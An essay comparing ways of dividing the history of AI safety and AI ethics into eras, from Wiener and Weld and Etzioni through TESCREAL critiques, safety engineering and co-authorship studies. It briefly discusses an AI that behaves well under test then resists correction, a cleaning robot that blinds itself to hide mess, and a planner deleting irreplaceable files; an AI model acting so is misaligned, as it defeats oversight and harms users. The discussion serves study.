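Beard and Torres say that the waves are not cohesive groups and that none replaced the one before it. Many researchers moved between them, often without noticing much change in their thinking. Bostrom appears in all three. The account of the systems wave includes his later classification of civilization's vulnerabilities, although that classification still concentrates on hazards. The waves are therefore best read as styles of research that began at different times and now exist side by side.

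Beard and Torres place themselves "squarely within the most recent paradigm", the systems wave, and their examples of it include Torres's work on the dangers of colonizing space and on people who might destroy the world deliberately. A history that leads up to its authors' own approach can be criticized as Whig history, but Beard and Torres credit the older approaches with valuable insights and estimate that a large share of researchers, perhaps a significant majority, were still effective altruists with longtermist convictions.

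Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp found even less sign of a new era. In 2021 they could see "no coherent alternative" to the "techno-utopian approach", under which they grouped transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. This approach combines the values of the first two waves. They called it an ideal type, meaning a simplified picture that real authors match to different degrees.

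Cremer and Kemp's citation figures suggest that the systems wave had little influence in the field when Beard and Torres described it. By May 2021, Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them, while the 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues had 24. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, and the newer paper had had only three years to attract readers. They also start the field with Bostrom's early papers, but they cite Beard and Torres for this, so their agreement does little to confirm the date.

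Cremer and Kemp think the techno-utopian approach has distorted policy on AI. Ord's *The Precipice* treats AI as the largest existential risk of the next century, but recommends research on aligned AI instead of delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp suggest this may be because AI is central to the techno-utopian future. But in 2023 Yudkowsky, one of the original singularitarians, called for an indefinite stop to large training runs. People with similar hopes for technology can therefore favour opposite policies, depending on how dangerous they think AI is.

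*Afterword* (Beard, 2023) moves Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, from the effective altruist wave to the transhumanist one. It describes the middle wave as a period of new centres, generous funders and weaker shared assumptions, without mentioning effective altruism by name. The boundary of that wave now depends on growth as much as on ethics. Beard adds that other people understand the field's history differently.

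In the same book, Beard and Bronson (2023) divide the past using the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. The clock stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953 and seventeen minutes in 1991, so its turning points follow the danger of nuclear war more than the values of researchers. Moynihan (2020), in *Existential risk and human extinction*, places the main change in a period that Beard and Torres treat as prehistory, the Enlightenment, when scientific predictions began to replace religious prophecies about the end of the world.

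### The TESCREAL bundle

Torres later gave a much harsher account of the same tradition. In 2024 Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which traces the goal of building artificial general intelligence back to Anglo-American eugenics. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist known for work on AI ethics. The acronym stands for seven movements or ideologies:

- transhumanism
- Extropianism, the organized transhumanism of the late 1980s and early 1990s
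- singularitarianism
- cosmism, which looks forward to humans merging with technology and living in virtual worlds
- Rationalism, the community that grew up around LessWrong
- effective altruism
- longtermism

Torres set out much of the evidence in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023):

- **People.** Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both Extropians, and went on to shape several of the later movements.
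- **Money.** Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind and co-founded two institutes that study existential risk.
- **Ancestry.** Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.
- **Ideas about intelligence.** Bostrom listed as an existential risk the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children. In an old email to the Extropian mailing list, he also claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. By Torres's account, he later apologized for using a racial slur but did not withdraw the claim.

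The movements share members, which is good evidence that they are connected. Huxley's career is weaker evidence, since someone can adopt a word without sharing its author's politics. Bostrom's concern about birth rates is stronger evidence of continuity, because it repeats a eugenic argument in the field's terms.

Gebru and Torres conclude that racism, ableism and other attitudes from the eugenics movement remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, and that developers use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. They recommend building systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols.

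This longer history has no clear eras. In the Truthdig article, Torres compares the movements to suburbs that have grown together without borders. Rice and Naik, by contrast, describe a separation from transhumanism after 2013, and Torres's work with Beard also treated effective altruism as a new wave with no prior commitment to transhumanism. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres does date the movement's start to the early 1990s and says it became enormously influential in Silicon Valley from about 2015.

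The place of AI safety in this history is doubtful. Torres writes that longtermists "pioneered" the field, but also that longtermism emerged from effective altruism in the early 2010s. SIAI had existed for a decade by then, so singularitarians have a better claim to have pioneered AI safety.

### Whether the origin of an idea affects its truth

Critics of alignment research have used this ancestry against it. *Views on AI aren't binary*, a 2023 paper on disputes between AI researchers, reports that some people in AI ethics think these ideologies undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of alignment work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on Gebru and Torres to argue that the humanity these movements promise to liberate does not include Black and marginalized people.

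Some replies object to the grouping itself. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* calls TESCREAL a "lazy concept" and compares it to a stereotype about people from Aberdeen. Ozy Brennan is more sympathetic in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agreeing that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders may miss, such as that AI will largely determine the future. But Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while Andreessen wants to speed it up. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both accept liberal democracy, and adds that an effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist.

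Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction within thirty years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. Brennan is mostly right about why people rank the dangers differently, but values also matter. Two people who agree that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction could still disagree about how much the present generation should sacrifice to reduce that risk, if only one of them gives weight to trillions of future lives.

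An idea's origins cannot show that it is false. Beard and Torres describe two early books on environmental collapse, by William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn, as "dripping with racial prejudice". Both books warned about soil erosion, which is real whatever Vogt and Osborn believed about race. Similarly, whether an AI system would resist being shut down depends on the system, and researchers can test it.

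Norbert Wiener, Richard Posner and Yoshua Bengio all seem to have reached similar worries about AI independently of these movements. This matters because the idea's origins could still weaken the case for AI risk if people believed in the danger only because they belonged to the movements.

The history is more useful for examining values. Cremer and Kemp say it is risky to rely on one unrepresentative view when people disagree about morality, though being unrepresentative does not make a view wrong. They propose studying the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having. Extinction would be terrible for the people who died, so someone can want to prevent it without wanting posthumans or trillions of simulated minds.

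Gebru and Torres's practical advice does not depend on the history of eugenics either. One reason for caution about AGI is that engineers can test a system more thoroughly when they know what it is for, and a general system has no fixed list of uses.

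## Eras in AI ethics and safety engineering

Supporters and critics of the TESCREAL movements both put superintelligence near the centre of the history of AI safety. AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, cover many of the same years but hardly mention superintelligence. Safety engineers start their histories earlier, with nuclear reactors and aircraft, and treat AI as one more hazardous technology.

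### Principles, technical fixes and power

Carly Kind, then director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organization, described three waves of AI ethics in VentureBeat's *The term ethical AI is finally starting to mean something* (2020). The waves differ in the remedy that people favoured.

Philosophers led the first wave, from 2016 to 2019, when organizations published 74 sets of ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Kind traces it to 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, which made general AI seem closer, and algorithms at Google and Facebook added to the chaos around the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election. Most of the principles were too general to apply to particular systems. Critics accused technology companies of "ethics washing", or using the principles to avoid regulation.

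Computer scientists led the second wave, which tried to make software fairer in response to two documented harms. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. In 2018, the *Gender Shades* study found that face recognition software from Microsoft and IBM made more mistakes on women and people of colour.

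Fairness turned out to have several meanings. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes individual fairness, which gives similar people similar treatment, from group fairness, which equalizes acceptance or error rates between groups, and notes that some fairness standards conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. A program flags 50 people in A, 40 of them correctly, and 20 people in B, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, it flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of its flags are correct. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in A who won't reoffend (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in B (5%). As long as some flags are right and some wrong, no program can equalize all three rates for groups that reoffend at different rates, so someone has to choose which kind of fairness matters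 most.

Kind objected that second-wave researchers asked whether a system worked but neglected to ask whether anyone should use it. The third wave, which Kind dated to 2020, was about power and justice. A Dutch court shut down a fraud detection system, Britain's Court of Appeal found police use of face recognition unlawful, and British students protested after the exam regulator's algorithm lowered tens of thousands of marks. Kind wanted more such challenges, mainly through audits, lawsuits, protests and bans.

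The waves overlap. Kind writes that the third "supersedes" the other two, but the second emerged while the first was still under way, and ProPublica's investigation came out in the first wave's opening year. Concern about bias is also much older. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published *Bias in Computer Systems* in 1996, and the London medical school's unfair screening program dates from the 1980s. Only the third wave has its own start date, and Kind proposed it before that year was over, too early to tell whether more court cases and protests would follow. The third wave also included audit tools that Kind's own institute was developing.

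### Whether to use the system at all

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale had drawn the same boundary as Kind's last one a year earlier, in *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, published by the LPE Project. He divided the research into two waves, an idea he borrowed from histories of feminism. First-wave researchers try to improve existing systems, while second-wave researchers ask whether anyone should use the systems and, if so, who should govern them.

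| Remedy | Kind, 2020 | Pasquale, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | First wave | – |
| Fairer and more accurate software | Second wave | First wave |
| Limits, bans and public control | Third wave | Second wave |

First-wave researchers want face recognition to work as well on minorities as on everyone else, while second-wave critics doubt that this helps people if the authorities use the technology to oppress them. Boing Boing's *Second wave Algorithmic Accountability* (2019) cites digital rights lawyer Cindy Cohn, who said that China made its systems more accurate on Black faces by obtaining an African country's driving-licence database, which also made it easier to round up Black people in China. Pasquale raised the same doubt about bringing more people into the financial system, since some phone loans in Kenya cost as much as 100% a year.

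Pasquale wanted second-wave critics to slow down AI use, partly to give first-wave researchers time to make repairs. In this account the first wave should "continue indefinitely", so the two waves are kinds of work more than eras. Pasquale's agreement with Kind is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both quote Julia Powles, who with Nissenbaum had already asked in 2018 which systems "really deserve to be built".

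The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe also counts three waves, but puts speculation about superintelligence in the first, bias and explainability in the second, and AI's environmental costs in the third. In all three schemes, the newest wave is the work that the scheme's author wanted to see more of. A historian would therefore need later evidence, such as papers or court cases, to show that the wave arrived.

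### Starting with accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents no matter how carefully people run them, because their parts interact in complicated ways and a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979.

In *Safeware* (1995), the computer scientist Nancy Leveson wrote about accidents involving software, including those caused by the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Earlier models had hardware interlocks to prevent overdoses, but the designers of the Therac-25 relied on software instead. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators and managers, so checking the code alone can't show that a system is safe.

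Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, go back further, to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on nuclear power. Starr helped invent formal risk analysis during the Cold War. He proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about one death a year for every 10,000 people, and that designers should aim for one in 100 million. He thought engineers should estimate risks but let the public and its representatives decide whether to accept them.

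None of these writers lists eras for AI safety, but a history built on their work might run as follows.

| Period | Main concern | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Cold War | How much risk a society should accept | Starr's analysis of nuclear power |
| From 1984 | Why complex systems fail | Perrow's *Normal Accidents* |
| From 1995 | Software as a cause of accidents | Leveson's *Safeware* |
| From about 2016 | Systems that learn from data | Research on noisy data and deliberate attacks |
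| From about 2023 | Whether AI companies meet older safety standards | Disputes over the companies' safety frameworks |

This division separates eras by the kind of hazard that engineers have to control. Under it, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* does not mark the start of a new era, and SIAI's first decade is a side branch. The lesson is to borrow methods that already work and to distrust companies that decide for themselves how much danger the public should bear.

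Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that the companies keep established safety terms but weaken their meaning. In established practice, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. The strictest common grade for safety equipment allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times the equipment is called on. AI companies have instead proposed safety cases for general-purpose models, with aims such as not causing "large-scale catastrophe" and no numerical target. Khlaaf and West compare this to approving a vehicle without knowing whether it is a car or an aircraft.

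The criticism is fair when a company says "safety case" to reassure a regulator. It is less fair to the wider field, because many people in it never belonged to the older tradition and, by Krueger's account, adopted the name only around 2015. Some safety engineers have also joined the newer field's discussions. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), for example, drew lessons from aircraft flight control for a conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute held in Berkeley.

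Credit for the newer methods is also disputed. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Building safety together* credits the most effective AI safety tools to a decade of interdisciplinary work on "Responsible AI". Its examples include red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Khlaaf and West consider AI companies' red-teaming a poor substitute for proper stress tests.

### What 383 papers can show

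Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tested the engineering view of the field by reviewing its literature. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed the references of 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of 2,783 papers. The number published each year had grown since 2016.

They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify its inputs. The rarest was "undesirable behaviour", which covers papers on extinction and on systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction. They concluded that AI safety extends the safety work of older industries. In a later article, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), Kasirzadeh called it "ahistorical" to treat AI as an exception to that tradition.

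The review is good evidence that a large body of practical work exists, but weaker evidence that extinction was a marginal concern. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out forums such as LessWrong and included preprints only when the reference search led to them. Burden and colleagues found most of the debate about the classic argument in such sources. The search also picked up any paper on AI or machine learning with a word such as "robust" in its title, abstract or keywords. Reviewers then removed papers that gave no safety motive, but the search still favours work on reliability.

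The claim about ancestry has a different weakness. Making an image classifier resistant to noise is similar to designing an aircraft to cope with faulty sensors, but the researchers who do it may never have read any aviation research. Skinner warned against inferring influence from such similarities. A better test of influence would be to count how many of the 383 papers cite Perrow, Leveson or other accident researchers.

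### Two fields from the mid-2010s

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace both AI ethics and AI safety to older research on technology and accidents, including Perrow's, but they think both fields took shape from the mid-2010s, when people began to put AI systems to practical use. That date suits ethics well, since its two main conferences both began in 2018, according to Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2026) in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They could find no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety. Some safety groups were already established by the mid-2010s, such as SIAI, which was about fifteen years old, and this is when they gained money and a technical agenda. The date also leaves out the 2005 machine ethics symposium, which took place before the two camps had separate institutions.

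AI safety and research on fairness formed at the same time but have different origins. Dean and colleagues trace AI safety to worries about machines that outgrow human control, and fairness research to studies of data mining, civil society investigations and discrimination law. The tension between the camps became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI training in an open letter. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas report that some researchers who also worked on AI's risks to society criticized the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers and neglecting harms that AI companies were already causing. Kind and Pasquale favoured a similar remedy for face recognition, so the camps disagreed more about the reasons for stopping than about whether to stop.

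### How rarely the two camps work together

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure the separation between AI safety and ethics research. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, they selected 6,442 on safety or ethics, using keywords and then a language model. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed, based on the keywords in their papers. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written together.

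Their headline result, that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp, covers fewer people than it seems to. They also report that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stay within their own camp. Those percentages imply about 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics for each link between the camps, and (2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%. The three numbers fit together only if the calculation leaves out every link to a mixed author, and mixed authors make up 51% of the network.

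Authors who work only on safety or only on ethics still strongly prefer links within their own camp, since random labels would put only about half of their links there. A second measure includes indirect links through other people. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are connected, about a fifth fewer than the 21.5% expected if the labels were random.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the bridge between the camps as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths across it. The figure is 53% when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network rather than the division between the camps.

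The results therefore support two recognizable groups with a large population between them. Bo and colleagues found something similar when they surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mostly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together. Even in this sample, technical researchers worked across disciplines less often than others.

Separate histories could help keep the groups apart. *What Is AI Safety?* points out that a discipline's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult. A student who learned the field's history from Burden and colleagues could miss the COMPAS investigation, and one who learned it from Kind would miss the shutdown problem. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that each group may then reinvent the other's ideas without citing them. They found that both already study transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

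However, nobody has shown that histories have this effect. Roytburg and Miller's data start in 2020, after both fields had formed, so the data cannot show whether they were moving apart or closer together before then. Separate conferences and funders could produce the same pattern even if every student read both histories.

### Machines that may resist correction

People who worry about loss of control reply that a history beginning with reactors and radiation machines leaves out what is new about AI. Safety engineering relies on tests to predict how a system will behave in use. If a valve fails once in 10,000 trials, engineers expect about the same rate in use, because a valve behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. A capable AI system with a goal of its own might recognize a test, behave well until it ended and then resist correction. Even a perfect test record would then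 be weak evidence of how the system would behave later.

Defining AI safety by engineering methods would also exclude much of the research on this problem. *What Is AI Safety?* gives the theory of instrumental convergence as an example, though its broader definition would also include work on bias. Nate Soares makes the related point in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* that people can already build AI that will not destroy the world, and that the hard part is making a system that is both safe and powerful enough to matter.

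Security engineers are used to intelligent opponents, and they try to limit the damage an intruder can do without first knowing what the intruder wants. In September 2026, after an AI incident involving OpenAI had reached data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Heidy Khlaaf said that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped it much sooner (AI Now Institute, *Related Press*). If she is right, the incident is evidence in favour of the older methods, at least for the systems of 2026, but it does not show how well they would contain a system more skilled than the engineers who built the defences against it.

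Kasirzadeh answers the objection about superintelligence by arguing that safety methods improve step by step, as aircraft inspections did over decades of learning from failures. But after each crash, people could still redesign the next aircraft. The dispute is about whether they could still make such corrections after losing control of an AI system, and evidence from aviation cannot resolve it.

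The two traditions overlap in their concern with corrigibility, people's ability to intervene and correct a system after building it. Dean and colleagues observe that a perfectly designed system would hardly need this. Safety engineers never assume perfect design, so they fit emergency stops to dangerous machines, but Starr, Perrow and Leveson did not have to plan for a machine with a reason to disable the stop.

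## The schemes compared on the same dates and works

The table below compares the dated schemes. A year counts as a boundary only if the scheme has a period on each side of it, so the year a history begins does not count. Pasquale's two waves and Gebru and Torres's seven movements are missing because they have no firm dates.

| Scheme | Criterion | Boundary years | Pivotal event |
|---|---|---|---|
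| Rice and Naik | Public attention and organizations | 1950, 2000, 2013, 2022 | Founding of SIAI; release of ChatGPT |
| Burden and colleagues | Rigour | 2000, 2014 | *Superintelligence* |
| Case | Kind of machine | 2000 | Spread of machines that learn from examples |
| Longterm Wiki | An organization, then a technology, then public standing | 2000, 2012, 2015, 2020 | Rise of deep learning |
| Ngo | What alignment researchers work on | 2015 | Founding of OpenAI |
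| Krueger | Reactions of other AI researchers | 2014, 2016, 2020, 2021 | *Superintelligence* |
| Table of 323 events, in five epochs | Money, methods and public attention | 2014, 2020, 2022, 2024 | Puerto Rico conference; release of ChatGPT |
| Beard and Torres | Values | 2002, 2009, 2014 | Bostrom's *Existential Risks* |
| Kind | Remedy for AI's harms | 2020 | Court rulings and protests over algorithms |
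| The field's name | Name in common use | 2015, 2020, 2025 | Adoption of "AI safety" |
| Safety engineering | Kind of hazard | 1984, 1995, 2016, 2023 | *Normal Accidents* |

The first nine rows are published schemes. The last two combine claims from several writers, so the counts that follow ignore them.

### Which boundaries recur

Seven of the nine published schemes have a boundary between 2013 and 2015. The exceptions are Case's scheme and Kind's, which only begins in 2016. Four schemes have a boundary in 2000 and four have one in 2020. The boundaries at 1950, 2002, 2009 and 2024 are each more than a year from any other scheme's boundary.

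Only two schemes have a boundary in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, but this is partly because of when the others were written. Kind was writing in 2020, and Beard and Torres's history ends that year. Krueger has not yet published the part of his memoir that covers the years after 2022. The Longterm Wiki treats ChatGPT as a major change, but includes it in an era that starts in 2020.

The cluster in 2013–2015 is larger than chance would produce. The nine schemes have 23 boundaries between 2000 and 2026, and seven of them fall in those three years. If the boundaries fell at random over the 27 years, a three-year stretch would contain about 23 × 3/27 = 2.6. This comparison slightly overstates the clustering, because 2013–2015 was chosen because it had the most boundaries. It also assumes that the authors chose their dates independently.

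### How independent the agreement is

The four schemes' agreement on 2000 is weak evidence for that date, because they offer only about two separate reasons for it. Rice and Naik start an era there because of SIAI, as does the Longterm Wiki. Burden and colleagues say they divide the past by rigour, but their account of the second era also opens with Yudkowsky founding SIAI. Case chose 2000 for an unrelated reason, the change from machines that reason to machines that recognize patterns, and it is a conveniently round number.

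Some of the histories probably share sources as well. Rice and Naik include *The Ignorance Explosion*, a 1974 article by Julius Lukasiewicz in the journal *Leonardo*, as do Burden and colleagues, and both histories mention it for the difficulty of predicting what would follow superintelligent machines. This unusual shared choice is better evidence of a common source than the presence of Good and Vinge in both, since almost anyone would include them. Rice and Naik took the article from Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline. Burden and colleagues cite the article itself, so they may have found it through his timeline and then read it. They did not copy everything, as they date SIAI's change of name to 2012, while Rice and Naik's table of periods puts it in 2013 or later.

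These writers also know one another's work. Burden and colleagues cite Ngo's arguments several times and take their definition of alignment from ARCHES, a paper by Critch and Krueger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* acknowledges detailed feedback from Krueger, who later used the paper to mark the start of an era. Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, is the central figure in Ngo's history. Their agreement on a date may therefore reflect what one community remembers.

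Despite these doubts, the boundary in 2013–2015 is the best supported, because its supporters chose it for different reasons. Burden and colleagues date it by a book, as does Krueger, and Ngo dates it by the founding of a company. In the table of 323 events, it is when funding arrived, and in Beard and Torres's history, it is when researchers arrived from disaster studies. These things could have happened ten years apart. Some of them helped cause others, since Open Philanthropy attended the Puerto Rico conference before it made AI a priority. The seven schemes are therefore not seven independent pieces of evidence, but by several measures the field did change in those years.

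The agreement on 2020 is partly a coincidence. Three of the schemes use that date because of language models, while Kind chose it because of court rulings and protests over algorithms that mostly had nothing to do with language models.

### Wiener's warning of 1960

Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* appeared in *Science* on 6 May 1960. Wiener argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits, and pointed to a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Machines act so quickly that people may be unable to stop one in time, so they need to be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. For instance, a machine that had learned strategy from war games might win by the rules of the game while sacrificing everything its country cared about.

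Nearly every scheme's dates put Wiener's article in the prehistory of AI safety. Rice and Naik list it in a period they call "scientific speculation", and Burden and colleagues do not mention it. Wiener fits better in Beard and Torres's category of scientists alarmed by their own fields, because he had spent much of his career on the theory of control.

People who know the article only as speculation will miss that Wiener based part of his argument on an existing program, and that a debate followed. Samuel, a leading AI researcher, published a refutation in *Science* later that year, arguing that a machine can only carry out its programmers' intentions. His refutation answers Muehlhauser's question about who had criticised such ideas before 1993.

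There is less evidence that Wiener founded anything. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does not cite him in any of its 170 references, although Dafoe and Russell credited him that same year with stating the problem. "Prehistory" is therefore a fair label for the influence of Wiener's article on later research, but a poor one for its content.

### Weld and Etzioni's cautious planner

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, asked how a program could avoid causing harm while following orders. The title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their examples, someone tells a "softbot", or software robot, to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup.

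They added two kinds of constraint to classical planning, in which a program searches for a series of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal.

- *dont-disturb(C)* forbids the agent to make C false at any step. If C is true in the starting state W₀, it must be true in every later state Wⱼ.
- *restore(C)* applies only to the final state. If C was true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the goal itself requires otherwise.

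The agent ranks *dont-disturb* above its orders, and its orders above *restore*. It would refuse to delete a file that had no backup, but it would leave a file uncompressed if it had no other way to do what the user asked. The *dont-disturb* constraints cannot contradict one another, because they forbid only new damage, and an agent that did nothing would obey them all.

Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint. If it finds a threat, it has four options:

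1. It can ignore the threat if the effect was already true at the start.
2. If the effect happens only under some condition, it can make sure that the condition is false.
3. It can satisfy the constraint in another way, for example by copying a file to tape before deleting it.
4. It can refuse the action and look for another.

The check is quick because its running time grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the size of the constraints. Weld and Etzioni preferred this to giving the agent a utility function, which might force it to compare every possible plan to find the best.

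The method has serious limits, which Weld and Etzioni acknowledged. The planner must know everything relevant about the starting state, nothing but the agent may change the world, and every action must have predictable effects. People also have to say in advance what the agent must not disturb. Weld and Etzioni called the paper's main contribution a "call to arms" and left open whether their constraints were the right way to represent harm.

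The paper is hard to fit into any scheme that treats work before 2000 as speculation, because it contains definitions, an algorithm and an analysis of the algorithm's running time. It is more formal than *Creating Friendly AI*, written seven years later. But Burden and colleagues say only that the "majority" of early thought was speculative, and they are concerned with risks comparable to extinction, which would exclude the deletion of files. Rice and Naik use a broader definition but have no entry for the paper. Their rule for the years before 2000 covers fiction and scientific speculation rather than algorithms.

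Weld and Etzioni's paper fits naturally into other schemes. The softbot is a good example of Case's first group of problems, in which a machine follows its instructions logically but lacks common sense. The paper also belongs in a history of safety engineering, since Weld and Etzioni cited Nancy Leveson's 1986 article on software safety and asked how their work related to it. The software era in that history starts with the book *Safeware*, which came out a year after their paper.

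In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article for *IEEE Computer*, Clarke (1993) considered what the laws implied for information technology. Seven years after the call to arms, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) published an explicit response to it, *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, at a workshop on software agents.

### Whether later side-effects research cites them

The kind of damage the softbot did is now usually called a "negative side effect". In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues cite Weld and Etzioni only near the end, in a list of other calls for work on safety. In the section on side effects, they instead credit an informal discussion of "low impact agents" that Stuart Armstrong posted in 2012.

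Later researchers have tended to start from the work of Amodei and colleagues. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) takes its problem from them, and *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) does not cite Weld.

The clearest omission is in classical planning, Weld and Etzioni's own subject. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues wrote in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022) that incomplete objectives seemed to be "an overlooked topic" in the classical planning literature. They presented the paper at the AAAI conference, where Weld and Etzioni had presented theirs in 1994, but did not cite them. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and Muise urged planning researchers to take up the problem, again without mentioning the earlier call. A full citation search might find papers that build on the 1994 work, but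 these examples suggest that much of the field started again without it.

The simplest measure in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* counts the facts that a plan changes, excluding changes specified in the goal. In the standard planning language the paper uses, a plan scores zero exactly when it satisfies Weld and Etzioni's *restore* for every fact and its negation. The main difference between the two approaches is that Klassen and colleagues' planner minimizes the count when it cannot reach zero, whereas Weld and Etzioni's planner drops any clean-up goal that it fails to achieve.

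Klassen and colleagues also looked at whether a plan stops others from reaching their goals. In one of their test worlds, a leaking truck drives to a factory, and animals cannot cross the oil it leaves behind. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts unnecessarily and blocked all three of the animals' goals. Minimizing the changes reduced them to 13 but still blocked all three goals. When the planner took the animals' goals into account, it blocked only one. Weld and Etzioni had already warned in 1994 that a tidy agent could interfere with other users because it did not know what they were trying to do.

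The 1994 paper's content makes it look like a foundation of side-effects research, but later researchers used it so little that it looks more like a side branch. A historian who called it a foundation would hide that lack of influence.

### The 2005 machine ethics symposium

In autumn 2005 the main American AI association held a symposium on machine ethics, where, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, researchers defined the field. The field's central question was how a machine could follow ethical principles in its own decisions. Mitchell Waldrop had called for such a field 18 years earlier, "in the spirit of Asimov's three laws of robotics".

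*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes what researchers later built. The HERA project writes ethical principles as logical formulas and permits or forbids an action according to which formulas are true. This lets it represent several ethical theories at once. Other researchers gave robots Asimov's laws as penalties, with the largest penalty for harming people. Penalties allow trade-offs that Weld and Etzioni's strict ranking does not, because enough small penalties can add up to more than a large one.

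In almost every scheme, the symposium is a side branch. Rice and Naik put it in a period they define by SIAI and transhumanism. The symposium is missing from the table of 323 events, although the table starts in the same year. Kind's history of AI ethics would make it prehistory, but it fits badly even there, because work in the first wave mostly set out principles for people and companies to follow.

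The label "side branch" hides how close the symposium's question was to one that other histories treat as central. A year earlier, Yudkowsky had asked in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* which values a powerful AI should act on, and Burden and colleagues treat that essay as a major step. Yudkowsky was thinking of a machine that might control the future, while machine ethicists mostly thought about more modest machines. If that difference matters, a historian can reasonably separate the two lines of work, but should give it as the reason, because both involved building values into a machine.

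A historian could even trace a separate line from Asimov's stories through Waldrop, Clarke, and Weld and Etzioni to the robots with penalties. This would make fiction the origin of a technical programme, and not only the early stage that Rice and Naik describe. But a shared interest in Asimov does not prove that these researchers learned from one another, and only Pynadath and Tambe clearly respond to another of these works.

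### The five problems of 2016

Amodei and colleagues worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of an AI system. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
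| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone, because it cannot ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use methods in an office that were safe only in a factory |

Side effects and reward hacking come from giving the robot the wrong objective. Oversight is difficult when people know what they want but find it impractical to check often whether the robot is doing it. The other problems arise while the robot is learning, or when it meets conditions its training did not cover.

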